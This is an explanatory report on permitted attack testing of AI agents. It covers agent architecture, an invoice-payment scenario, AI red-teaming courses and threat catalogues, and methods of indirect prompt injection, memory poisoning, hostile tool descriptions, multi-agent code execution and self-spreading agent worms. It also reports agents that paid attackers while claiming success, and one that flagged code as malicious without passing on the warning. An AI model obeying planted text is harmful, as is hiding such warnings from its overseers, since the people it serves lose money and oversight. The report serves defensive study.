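# Offensive testing of AI agents: training, supply-chain risk, incident response and forensics

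## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to attack one with permission?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. A tool is any function that the program can run at the model's request, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. That work often requires an agent to hold passwords or access keys while reading material that strangers wrote.

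Offensive testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before an unauthorized attacker does. Security testers have attacked networks and web applications under contract for decades, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI agents. However, their working assumption that a well-built program handles commands and text as different kinds of thing applies poorly to agents.

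### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, turns that text into action in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on a programmer's own machine. The harness takes the user's request and assembles a prompt, the full text sent to the model. The model then generates either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

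The user's words are a small part of the prompt. In Codex, the prompt starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the developer's instructions. It then describes the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command may access) and the working folder before the user's message appears. Each message has a role, and the roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

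The prompt also keeps growing, because each new one begins with the whole of the previous one. A web page that the agent fetched at step three is therefore still in the prompt at step forty, when the next action may be an email to a customer. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not keep a hostile sentence from the original.

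Some applications give the model much less choice than Codex does. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) separate applications whose source code fixes the order of the steps from applications where the model picks the next step at run time, and they judge that most existing applications have a fixed order. A fixed order limits what an attacker can make the application do, but it doesn't restrict what the model reads at each step.

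### Where an agent's text and tools come from

Memory is what an agent retains from earlier steps or sessions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software security non-profit, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts one session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. An application with long-term memory typically stores past exchanges on disk, word for word or in summary, and can recall them weeks later.

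Retrieval works like memory, but with documents instead of conversations. The application searches a knowledge base (such as a store of contracts, manuals or letters) for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt before the model responds.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through it. The server may run on the same machine as the agent or belong to another company. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. This figure reflects activity more than the number of users, since automated builds download the same kit repeatedly. The new version requires web requests to include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block a call without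 parsing the rest of the request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation describes a design in which the host, the application that contains the agent, keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs, and the host enforces the boundaries between servers. How much protection this gives depends on the host. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

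A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. Under the open Agent Skills standard, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill at start-up. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and runs scripts or opens further files as the instructions require. Anthropic devised the format, and its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt. Even an unused skill therefore places its author's words there. The agent can also run a skill's script without loading the script into the prompt, so the model may run code it has never read. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly first.

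Agents also pass messages and tasks to one another, and a group that does so is called a multi-agent system. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, standardises these exchanges. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: an Agent Card, which lists what an agent can do and how to reach it; a Task, which has an identifier and a state; a Message; and an Artifact, which is the product of the task. An agent uses MCP to call a tool and A2A to delegate a job to another agent. The delegating agent learns how the task is progressing, but not what tools, memory, model or plan the other agent is using, or what it has read while working.

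### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives all of this material, including the developer's rules and the email from a stranger, as one sequence of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text.

SQL injection is a similar problem in ordinary software. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field on a web page, and a careless program inserts it into a command that the database then executes. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never executes a value. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token from all the tokens so far. In the paper's example,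 a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line of text ordering the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as data.

The roles in a Codex prompt mark how much weight each passage should have. Developers train models to respect these roles, but no mechanism outside the model enforces them, so they do not separate instructions from data the way a database does. David C groups this training with detecting attacks and labelling untrusted passages, because all three lay a distinction over a technology that lacks it. These measures make attacks harder, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one of them to work. David C infers from how current models operate that there is a good chance no full cure will come, and that level of confidence seems right.

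David C proposes instead treating the model as a confused deputy, a security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges gets to act on their behalf. OWASP gives the example of an agent that is allowed to run database queries that the person instructing it could not run directly. Limits on each separate tool are not enough, because an agent can chain tools, fetching confidential data with one and putting it in a visible reply with another.

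On this view, the designer should assume that somebody will fool the model, and should put the limits in ordinary code that no text can override. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

### An invoice system and its trust boundaries

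In a hypothetical example, a company uses three agents to process supplier invoices. The reader agent extracts names, amounts and account numbers from the documents suppliers send. The planner agent decides what to pay and when. The payments agent calls the bank tool. The company's code fixes the order in which the agents run, but the model chooses the tool calls within each step.

The agents share a knowledge base of invoices, contracts and supplier letters, which the reader adds to and the planner searches. They also share a long-term memory of earlier decisions. All three query a hosted model, which an AI company runs on its own servers. A separate document classifier sorts incoming files into invoices, reminders and everything else. It is an open-weight model, meaning its developer published the parameters, and the company runs a downloaded copy in-house. An open-source Python framework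 runs the loops and passes messages between the agents. The system also has two MCP servers. One comes from an outside developer, and the company installed it to search its supplier records. The other is the company's own, and it holds the bank credentials and submits payments.

The reader agent stores a poisoned document in the knowledge base on Monday. On Thursday the planner agent retrieves it, and the payments agent sends €48,000 to the wrong account.

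A trust boundary, in this setting, is a point where material from outsiders meets the company's authority. The invoice system has at least six.

| Boundary | What arrives from outside | The authority it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email to reader agent | Documents from anyone who has the address | Permission to write to the knowledge base |
| Knowledge base and memory to planner agent | Passages that began in suppliers' documents | The decision to pay |
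| Planner agent to payments agent | Payment orders with details from those passages | Access to the bank tool |
| Supplier-records server to the agents | An outside developer's code, tool descriptions and search results | Company records and a place in the prompt |
| Hosted model to all three agents | Responses from another company's servers | The choice of each tool call |
| Downloads to the company's machines | The classifier, the framework and the packages it needs | Permission to run there |

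The boundary between the knowledge base and the planner agent is the easiest to overlook because it is entirely inside the company. By Thursday, the poisoned document has been stored among the company's own contracts for three days. Unless the system recorded where each document came from, nothing in the planner's prompt distinguishes the poisoned document from the contracts. Under the Willison and Bista rule, the planner could not make payments while reading a supplier's text, but the rule can't be applied if nobody can tell which text came from a supplier.

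The company also can't follow the rule to the letter, because a supplier's invoice is supposed to lead to a payment. But it can use ordinary code to limit which parts of the invoice may have an effect. The amount can come from the invoice, but the account number should come from a supplier record that a person has approved and no agent can edit. The bank server should reject any other account number. That check would have stopped the €48,000 payment regardless of what the model had read.

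It would not help against an attack on the components. A company's AI supply chain is the models, datasets, packages, tools and services from which it builds an AI system, and a machine-readable inventory of them is an AI bill of materials. Someone who tampers with the Python framework, for instance, can attack the system without sending the company an invoice.

### Three kinds of test, and what permission changes

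A vulnerability scan is an automated search for potential weaknesses, such as software versions with known flaws. A penetration test tries to exploit weaknesses to establish whether they are real. Outsiders often treat the two as the same. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places scanning under identifying targets and penetration testing under validating vulnerabilities. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* adds that such tests often involve real attacks on real systems, and that most look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would.

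NIST's *red team exercise* entry defines the term as a simulated attempt, in real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise assesses the organisation as well as its systems. In AI, people often use "red teaming" more loosely to mean any hostile probing of a model.

For the invoice company, a scan would compare the Python framework and both MCP servers with lists of known flaws. It would probably miss the weakness behind Thursday's payment, because those lists cover flaws in particular software versions, not a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. Penetration testers would send the reader agent doctored invoices and see whether any led to a call to the bank tool. A red team would try to get money into its own account by any route the company allowed, perhaps including a phone call to the accounts department. It would also find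 out whether anyone in the company noticed.

Much of what these testers do looks the same as crime. Computer-misuse laws such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act distinguish the two by whether the owner authorised the access, so testers need specific permission before they begin. The usual document is the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test, established before it starts.

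A company can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The invoice company can let testers attack its three agents and its knowledge base, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the bank, the supplier whose letterhead the testers copy or the AI company that hosts the model. This limit matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may carry the attack into somebody else's system without the tester doing anything more.

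An organisation that permits an attack also takes on duties. Because a test can disrupt the service, Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to use skilled assessors, log their actions and run tests on duplicates of live systems. They also recommend analysing root causes afterwards, so that the findings lead to repairs.

Incident response is the work that follows an attack made without permission: stopping the harm, finding the cause, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. Digital forensics is the part of that work that establishes what happened, by preserving and interpreting digital records in a way that other people can check. After Thursday's payment, responders would cut the payments agent's access to the bank and ask the bank to recall the money. Investigators would trace the payment back to Monday's document and then to the function call through which hostile content first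 entered the application, which Cai and colleagues call the compromise entry point. Responders need to copy the knowledge base and the memory before wiping them, because wiping removes the poisoned document but also destroys the evidence of how it got in.

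## What do courses in attacking AI systems teach, and how do they examine it?

Most courses in attacking AI systems are for people who already test networks or web applications. Three of them, all from established security-training organisations, are OffSec's AI-300, EC-Council's COASP and the SANS Institute's SEC536. All three teach prompt injection and attacks on agents, but only COASP has a module on what to do after an attack.

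### What the three courses cover

OffSec divides AI-300 into eleven modules. After an introduction, students practise reconnaissance, finding out what AI systems a target runs and what those systems depend on. They then attack single agents through their prompts, memory and tools. The next module covers multi-agent systems and the A2A protocol, and students practise altering messages between agents and impersonating one of them. Further modules cover retrieval, MCP and other tool connections, the supply chain, and the underlying servers and cloud platforms. One covers embeddings, the lists of numbers a retrieval system uses to represent the meaning of a text. Attackers can sometimes recover sensitive data from them. Students then learn threat modelling, which means identifying valuable assets, trust boundaries and likely routes of attack. The last module is a full red-team exercise against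 a simulated company.

OffSec teaches all of this from the attacker's side. Students learn to map a target without alerting its defenders, and in the supply-chain module they plant malicious components before a system goes live. OffSec presents threat modelling, which defenders also use, as a way of studying targets. No module covers incident response, forensics or bills of materials.

EC-Council's brochure *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* describes COASP, a five-day course with ten modules. Students are expected to have three years' experience in security. The course covers more than agents, which share one module with multi-model systems. Another module is on adversarial machine learning, an older field in which an attacker makes small changes to an image or a recording so that a model misclassifies it, and another is on corrupting training data. Six of the ten modules, from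 prompt injection to security testing, end their list of aims with defensive measures.

COASP's tenth module, on incident response and forensics, aims to teach students to detect and respond to incidents involving AI, collect and analyse logs and other digital evidence, and work out root causes. EC-Council also promises that students will learn to assess supply-chain risk with "SBOM/MBOM approaches". An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is an inventory of the packages in a program, and an MBOM is presumably the equivalent for models.

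The course gives only a short introduction to each subject. EC-Council's sales page lists the tenth module as 55 minutes long. The ten modules total just over nine hours, but the course lasts five days, so these figures probably cover only the recorded lessons and exclude the 30 lab exercises. Bills of materials appear in the list of skills but not among the aims of the supply-chain module.

*SEC536*, by Nethercott and Douglas, is the shortest of the three, with ten labs over two days or twelve hours of self-paced study. The labs begin with AI assistants, prompt injection and computer vision, and end with agents and MCP servers. In one exercise, students chain indirect prompt injections across several agents to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. SANS labels the course "alpha", software developers' term for an early version.

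| | AI-300 | COASP | SEC536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Own module | Own module | One lab |
| Multi-agent systems | Own module, with A2A | Part of the agents module | Injection across agents |
| MCP | Module shared with other tools | Not listed | One lab |
| Supply chain | Own module | Module shared with infrastructure | Listed only as a benefit to employers |
| Bills of materials | Not listed | Listed as a skill | Not listed |
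| Incident response | Not listed | Module shared with forensics | Not listed |
| Forensics | Not listed | Module shared with incident response | Not listed |
| Length | 50 to 100 hours | 5 days | 2 days |
| Exam | 24 hours, practical | 6 hours, mostly multiple choice | None listed |

In the invoice example, a tester trained on AI-300 should be able to reproduce the attack that led to the €48,000 payment and look for other routes to the bank tool. The company would also need somebody who knows how to preserve the poisoned document and related records. Of the three courses, only COASP claims to teach any of these preservation skills.

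A course might reasonably leave out incident response, because large organisations usually have separate teams for testing and incident response, and a course that tries to teach both may teach neither well. But testers also need to know what evidence an investigation depends on. A tester who gets a false payment through the invoice system can then check whether the logs would let an investigator trace the payment to Monday's document. If they wouldn't, that is a separate finding, and a purely offensive syllabus gives students little reason to look for it.

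### The catalogues behind the courses

Course designers do not have to invent their own list of attacks. They can draw on public catalogues, and three matter most for agents.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026) is the broadest of these catalogues. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, started it in 2020. It groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at that stage, such as gaining some level of access to a model. Under each tactic are techniques, the ways to achieve that goal. MITRE also publishes case studies and mitigations. A tester can use ATLAS to plan an attack and to label the finding in a report.

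In September 2025, MITRE added a field to ATLAS that grades each technique by how well its use has been established (*Updates*, 2025). "Feasible", for instance, means that researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting. A tester with two weeks for a job can use the grades to decide what to try first.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is narrower and easier to read. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. It covers agents that plan, act and make decisions across complex workflows. One entry is rogue agents, which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes as compromised agents whose actions conflict with their original purpose. OWASP describes the list as the product of research, review and expert input, so it is an informed judgement about the main risks. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads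 OWASP's work on agents, called these risks the lived experience of the first organisations to adopt agents, which may be true, but the list doesn't measure how often they occur.

The third catalogue is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads use this list for the risks of a model as one component of an application, and their agentic list once the model has tools, a memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. The payments agent in the invoice system would therefore come under the agentic list. In practice the two lists overlap, because the third entry on the LLM list is Excessive Agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act.

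### Votes and incidents in the 2026 list

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions of its LLM list by practitioner votes. For the 2026 edition, it also used incident records. Votes counted for 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security.

According to ReversingLabs, citing the project's co-founder Steve Wilson, the team collected the 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail for the classifiers to sort. The project leads gave the votes more weight than the records because they did not want a single noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement.

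The incident record carried a quarter of the weight, which was still enough to change the order. Misinformation, which covers false or misleading output that a person or another program then acts on, rose from ninth to seventh. Voters put it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top of the incident record. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third with support from both votes and incidents. Unbounded Consumption, in which an attacker runs up a victim's costs or exhausts its computing capacity, rose from tenth to sixth, mainly because of the votes. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other entries as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, data and model poisoning, hidden context exposure, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

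Prompt injection stayed first on OWASP's list, although it would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the small number of recorded incidents to a "defense effect", in which security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database.

This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if successful injections were rare, or if victims seldom reported them. The choice of databases probably matters too, because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many customers use, and an attack on one company's invoice system might never appear in them. Some injections may also be recorded under another heading, such as the harmful action that followed. Prompt injection's first place therefore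 depends on the votes. The best reason to accept it is still David C's argument that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, which does not depend on the votes or the incident count.

In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition, Wilson, like David C, concludes that designers should limit what a manipulated model can do. A course that followed this advice would cover what a manipulated agent can access as well as how to manipulate it. AI-300's threat-modelling module and COASP's defensive aims could both accommodate this.

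Not all the courses have caught up with the 2026 edition of the list. EC-Council still cites the 2025 edition in its brochure and on its sales page, and COASP's module on prompt injection uses the older edition's term "system prompt leakage". The 2026 edition renamed that entry and broadened it to cover other hidden context. OffSec cites no edition of any catalogue in the AI-300 syllabus. Nethercott and Douglas promise to cover threats "beyond the OWASP top 10" without saying which OWASP top 10 they mean.

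Citing last year's edition does limited harm, because most of the categories carried over and a change in rank may affect what a company repairs first but not how an attack works. Omitting a subject is more serious. COASP's published modules do not mention MCP, although one covers the abuse of tools, plugins and APIs more generally. EC-Council also lists 23 ATLAS techniques that the course teaches, and none of their names refers to an agent, its memory or its tools. MITRE had added techniques for agents in September 2025, about six months before COASP's launch date. The course does include labs on attacking agents, so the list may understate what students practise.

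### What the exams test

OffSec's AI-300 exam leads to a certificate called OSAI+. In *AI-300*, OffSec describes a 24-hour practical exercise, supervised by a member of its staff, in which candidates must break into a simulated company that uses AI. They must find weaknesses, exploit them and document what they did.

COASP's six-hour exam has 65 multiple-choice questions and five practical tasks. The pass mark is between 70% and 80%. EC-Council does not say in either document how much the practical tasks count towards the score. If all 70 questions counted equally, a candidate could fail every practical task and still score 93%. The tasks may carry extra weight, but an employer who cares about practical skill should ask about the weighting before relying on the certificate.

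SEC536 lists no exam. It gives twelve continuing-education credits as a record of taking the course, and security professionals can use them to renew certificates they already hold.

Practical exams have an advantage over multiple-choice ones because attacks on agents often run through several components, and a tester has to learn from each failure what to try next. For example, a tester might need to work out which documents a planner agent retrieves, get a false account number into one of them and follow the result as far as the bank tool. A multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows that a knowledge base can be poisoned, but not whether they could carry out that attack or write it up so that an engineer can repair the weakness.

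A practical exam also does not test everything a tester needs. It covers only the weaknesses that the examiners built into the simulated company, while 65 short questions can cover the whole syllabus. Candidates know that there is a way in, but on a real job there may not be, and the tester has to decide when to stop and how strongly the failed attempts suggest that the system is secure. Breaking into a practice system also does not show that a candidate would respect the limits on a live one.

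An exam could combine a short written paper on law, evidence and the handling of other people's data with a long practical on attack and reporting. COASP nominally combines the two formats, but five practical tasks within a six-hour exam leave much less time for a long attack chain than OffSec's 24 hours do.

### What a certificate proves

In its marketing brochure, EC-Council claims that COASP is "the first credential built specifically for AI red teamers" and the only credential of its kind with demonstrable outcomes. OffSec also sells a certificate for AI red teamers, with an entirely practical exam. On the COASP sales page, EC-Council mentions the Certified LLM Security Professional as another AI security certificate that covers some of the same ground.

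The statistics on that page also need care. EC-Council states in one place that prompt injection affects over 73% of production AI deployments, and in another that over 73% of language models are vulnerable to it. These are different claims, since one model can serve thousands of deployments. EC-Council's source is Resecurity, a security company, which cites OWASP's 2025 list. EC-Council also states that 87% of organisations report AI-driven attacks, but that term normally means attacks in which the attacker uses AI, whereas COASP mostly teaches attacks on AI systems.

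EC-Council offers testimonials and salary figures as evidence of the certificate's value. Two students praise the labs and the practical focus. The salaries are medians for job titles, such as $183,000 for an AI security engineer and $112,000 for an AI data engineer. They include people without the certificate, and some of the jobs have little to do with attacking systems. Neither the testimonials nor the salaries show that certified people do better work than uncertified people with the same experience. The OffSec and SANS course pages don't make that comparison either.

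Researchers could test the certificates fairly by giving certified and uncertified testers of similar experience the same unfamiliar agent, then comparing which weaknesses they found, how many false alarms they raised and whether engineers could act on their reports. They would need to match experience carefully, because COASP asks for three years of it and OffSec aims AI-300 at experienced professionals. People who pass may well have been better than average before they enrolled.

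Without results of that kind, an employer should treat each certificate as evidence only of what its exam tested. An OSAI+ certificate is good evidence that the holder once broke into a realistic practice system under supervision and documented the attack. A COASP certificate shows that the holder knows the vocabulary and main ideas of a wide field, including some incident response and forensics, but it is weaker evidence of practical skill. A sample of the candidate's own work, such as a report on a practice system with a working fix, would probably be better evidence than either certificate.

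### How fast a syllabus dates

The subject is changing quickly, as the growth of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue shows. In autumn 2025, it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. EC-Council later counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, as seems likely, the total number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by about half. Much of the new material concerns agents and language models. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that a single project helped develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

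The A2A and MCP protocols both had new versions in 2026, so a lab built on last year's versions may teach details that no longer apply. COASP holders must earn 120 continuing-education credits over three years to keep the certificate, but this doesn't guarantee that they study the parts of the field that have changed.

Other parts of a syllabus will last much longer. The attacks on MCP servers in SEC536 include SQL injection, which is decades old, and name collision, in which two tools share a name and the agent may call the wrong one. A student who understands the confused deputy, or why a program should not trust a name or a piece of text, can apply the idea to a protocol that doesn't exist yet.

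Labs become outdated faster than the rest of a course, which is a problem for practical exams because they depend on labs. Examiners can rewrite a multiple-choice question in an afternoon, but a simulated company takes much longer to rebuild, and replacing its model with a newer one may break attacks that the exam relies on. Anyone choosing a course can ask the provider when it last rebuilt the labs and which models and protocol versions they run.

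## How does an attack enter one agent and spread to others?

Most attacks these courses teach begin when an outsider supplies text to a model that can take actions. The text may arrive in a document, sit in the agent's memory for weeks or form part of a tool's description. It becomes dangerous when the agent holds credentials that the outsider lacks. If the agent passes work to other agents, it can pass the text on too.

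### Documents and tool results

Indirect prompt injection requires an agent that reads material an attacker can write and has at least one tool that can do something the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's network and may not know which model the agent uses. Once a tool has fetched the attacker's text, the model chooses its next tool call with that text in its context.

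An attack may cause an agent to make a tool call that nobody requested, such as sending an email that contains private files. It may also change one detail of a requested call, which *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls parameter injection. A changed detail is harder to spot because the agent appears in the log to be doing its job.

Ma and colleagues describe a simulated bank in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. When the bill contained a blunt command addressed to the AI assistant, a filter removed the command and the attack failed. The researchers' software then rewrote the bill so that the attacker's account appeared as an updated payment destination, laid out like the other billing details. The filter removed none of this text, and the agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

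Almost nothing in the rewritten bill looks like an instruction to a machine. It resembles an old fraud in which a letter tells an accounts department that a supplier has changed banks. An agent that pays bills has to take some details from them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a saved run from the same simulated bank in which the agent read a bill and, in its next action, sent money to the account number on it. When the bill is honest, the user wants the agent to do this. The dependable control is therefore the rule from the invoice example, in which ordinary code accepts an account number only from an approved supplier record.

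### Memory

Memory poisoning works on agents that store outside material and later retrieve it without a record of its origin. Cai and colleagues divide the attack into a poisoning phase and an exploitation phase, which usually happen in separate runs of the application. The attacker needs to act only during the poisoning phase. Days later, an ordinary request retrieves the planted passage, and the model acts on it. Sometimes the attacker plants the passage outside the application, for instance by editing a document in the knowledge base directly. The application's own records then contain traces of only the exploitation phase.

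Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the attack as a sequence: hostile content enters storage, a model later reads it, and the model takes a high-risk action. They argue that for agents, reading a file is more dangerous than writing to it, the traditional main concern of security engineers, because reading changes what the program does next. A poisoned file does nothing until it is read by a model with access to tools that can cause damage.

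Zha and Wang analysed the source code of three open-source agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. They found 31 kinds of stored content that an agent could write and that later re-entered a prompt. Some re-entered without any request from a user, because the framework wakes the agent at intervals to check a file of pending tasks. Twenty-six of the 31 entered the user's part of the prompt, and the other five entered the system prompt. Models followed planted text more often in the user's part, but Zha and Wang give the rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

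The harm outlasts the session in which it began. In an OWASP example, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until the agent's memory lists chartered flights as free.

A defender can break the chain when an agent writes to memory or when it reads from it. For writes, Zha and Wang propose keeping free-form summaries out of trusted memory and admitting only entries of a declared type. For reads, they propose keeping a label on anything that came from outside and withdrawing high-risk tools from an agent that has just read it. They prove that if the software enforces these rules everywhere, planted content can't go from being stored to causing a harmful action. The proof assumes the labels survive, so it doesn't cover unlabelled copies or summaries.

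When an agent handles payments, typed entries won't keep out an attacker's account number, because it has the same form as a supplier's. OWASP also recommends regular snapshots of memory, so that a company can restore an earlier version once it discovers the poisoning.

### Tool descriptions

A tool's developer writes its description, which is usually in the prompt before the user asks for anything. An attack can enter this way when nobody reviews the description, or when the server can change it afterward.

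A hostile tool description can change how an agent uses other tools. In the invoice system, the outside developer's supplier-search server could describe its tool as the required source of account numbers for all payments. The planner would then look up each account there and pass a false number to the payments agent, while the bank server worked as designed. A malicious tool may not need to run, since its description is already in the prompt alongside the others.

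A company can defend against this by treating a tool description like code. Someone reads it before installation, and the host keeps a copy and refuses to load the server if the text has changed. OWASP advises developers to validate tool metadata before it reaches an agent. Keeping outside servers away from any agent that can make payments gives stronger protection, because an agent misled by a description then has no payment tool to misuse.

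The prompt injection measurements later in this section provide little evidence about this route, because Ma and colleagues assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy and let their attacker write only to the content the tools return.

### The agent's own credentials

All three routes end with a tool call that succeeds because the agent's credentials are valid, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. A bank, for example, will pay an order that carries an authorised customer's key. The attacker can do as much damage as the credentials allow, which is often far more than the task requires. OWASP warns that agents tend to inherit permissions from a user's session or a service account, and that service accounts may lack the oversight that human sessions get.

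The control is to issue credentials limited to the task. The payments agent could receive a key that can pay only one approved supplier, up to the amount of one open invoice, and expires that evening. An attacker who controlled the whole prompt could then do little more than pay that invoice early.

Credential theft is a separate danger. An attacker who steals an agent's permanent identity can call the company's systems directly, as OWASP points out, bypassing the guardrails around the model. Better training can't prevent the use of a stolen key, so the harness should store keys where the model can't read them and attach them to a call only after the model has chosen it.

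### What a second agent adds

A message from another agent is also text in a prompt, but the receiving agent often trusts it more than a web page. Developers build multi-agent systems so that agents act on one another's reports, and a planner that rejected everything the reader agent sent would get no work done.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates such an attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In a typical set-up, an orchestrator agent chooses which agent works next. One agent opens files, another browses the web and a third runs code. The attacker writes a file that looks like an error message saying that the file must be run before it can be read. When a user asks for the file's contents, the file-reading agent passes the message to the orchestrator, which treats it as a genuine status report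 and has the code-running agent run the file, giving the attacker control of the computer.

The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ran each variant ten times. When the attack started from a web page, they report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the system. In most of the systems, the rates they list for individual models average higher than this, so the summary figures are probably not too high. Earlier indirect prompt injection texts almost never worked in the same systems.

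GPT-4o never ran this kind of code when a user asked for it outright, and it refused 72% of those requests. Inside the hijacked systems, where the request reached it as the next step in an ordinary repair, it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web-page trials. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent marked the code as malicious but reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warning. A safety check in one agent is of little use unless its result can stop the whole run.

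These models are now old, and the rates may not hold for newer ones. The design weakness is less likely to disappear with a new model, because orchestrators still have to act on error reports.

Other weaknesses come from the connections between agents:

- **Impersonation.** If agents don't authenticate one another, an attacker can send the payments agent an order in the planner's name. Cryptographic signatures prevent this, but a signature shows only who sent a message. If the planner has read a poisoned document, its false order will carry a valid signature.
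- **Delegated authority.** The reader agent can't pay anyone, but it can influence the planner, and the planner can give orders to the payments agent. Zha and Wang demonstrate the same kind of escalation, in which an agent limited to files and messages gets a more privileged agent to act for it. OWASP advises developers to block such delegation unless a predefined workflow allows it. A stricter rule would give each delegated task only the permissions that both agents have.
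- **Shared memory.** One poisoned entry can mislead every agent that reads it. In OWASP's example, an attacker plants a false refund policy in a customer-service system, and other agents then apply it. Separate stores for each agent limit the spread, at the price of some duplicated work.

OWASP also suggests requiring several agents to agree before a critical decision. This helps only if the agents have independent evidence. Three agents that search the same poisoned knowledge base may all agree on the wrong account number.

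### Instructions that copy themselves

Planted text spreads furthest when it includes an instruction to pass itself on. Researchers first showed this in small simulations. According to Triedman and colleagues, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used self-copying prompts to cause harmful actions in over 80% of tests with GPT-4o, and Cohen and colleagues spread such a prompt through a simulated company email system.

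In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, inside an isolated network. An OpenClaw agent can join group chats, run commands and edit its own configuration file, which the program loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. An infected agent urges a newcomer to add lines of instructions to that file. After its next restart, the newcomer follows those instructions, and when it next talks in a shared channel, it urges other agents to add them too.

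The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, delivering the lines through a web page, a skill or a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the newcomer saved the lines, executed them after a restart and passed them on. The success rate was 63% overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. An infected agent had up to three attempts at each newcomer, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 the retries raised the success rate from 54% to 78%.

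Attacks delivered through a skill succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 51% for web pages and 55% for direct messages. One likely reason is that installing a skill normally involves following its set-up instructions, so the harmful step looks routine.

The infection also survived restarts. In all 90 trials of a separate set, the planted lines were still in the configuration file after five restarts, and the agents carried them out again at 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. OpenClaw loads this file into the system prompt, so Zha and Wang's "lower" compliance rate in the system prompt may still be high enough for an attacker.

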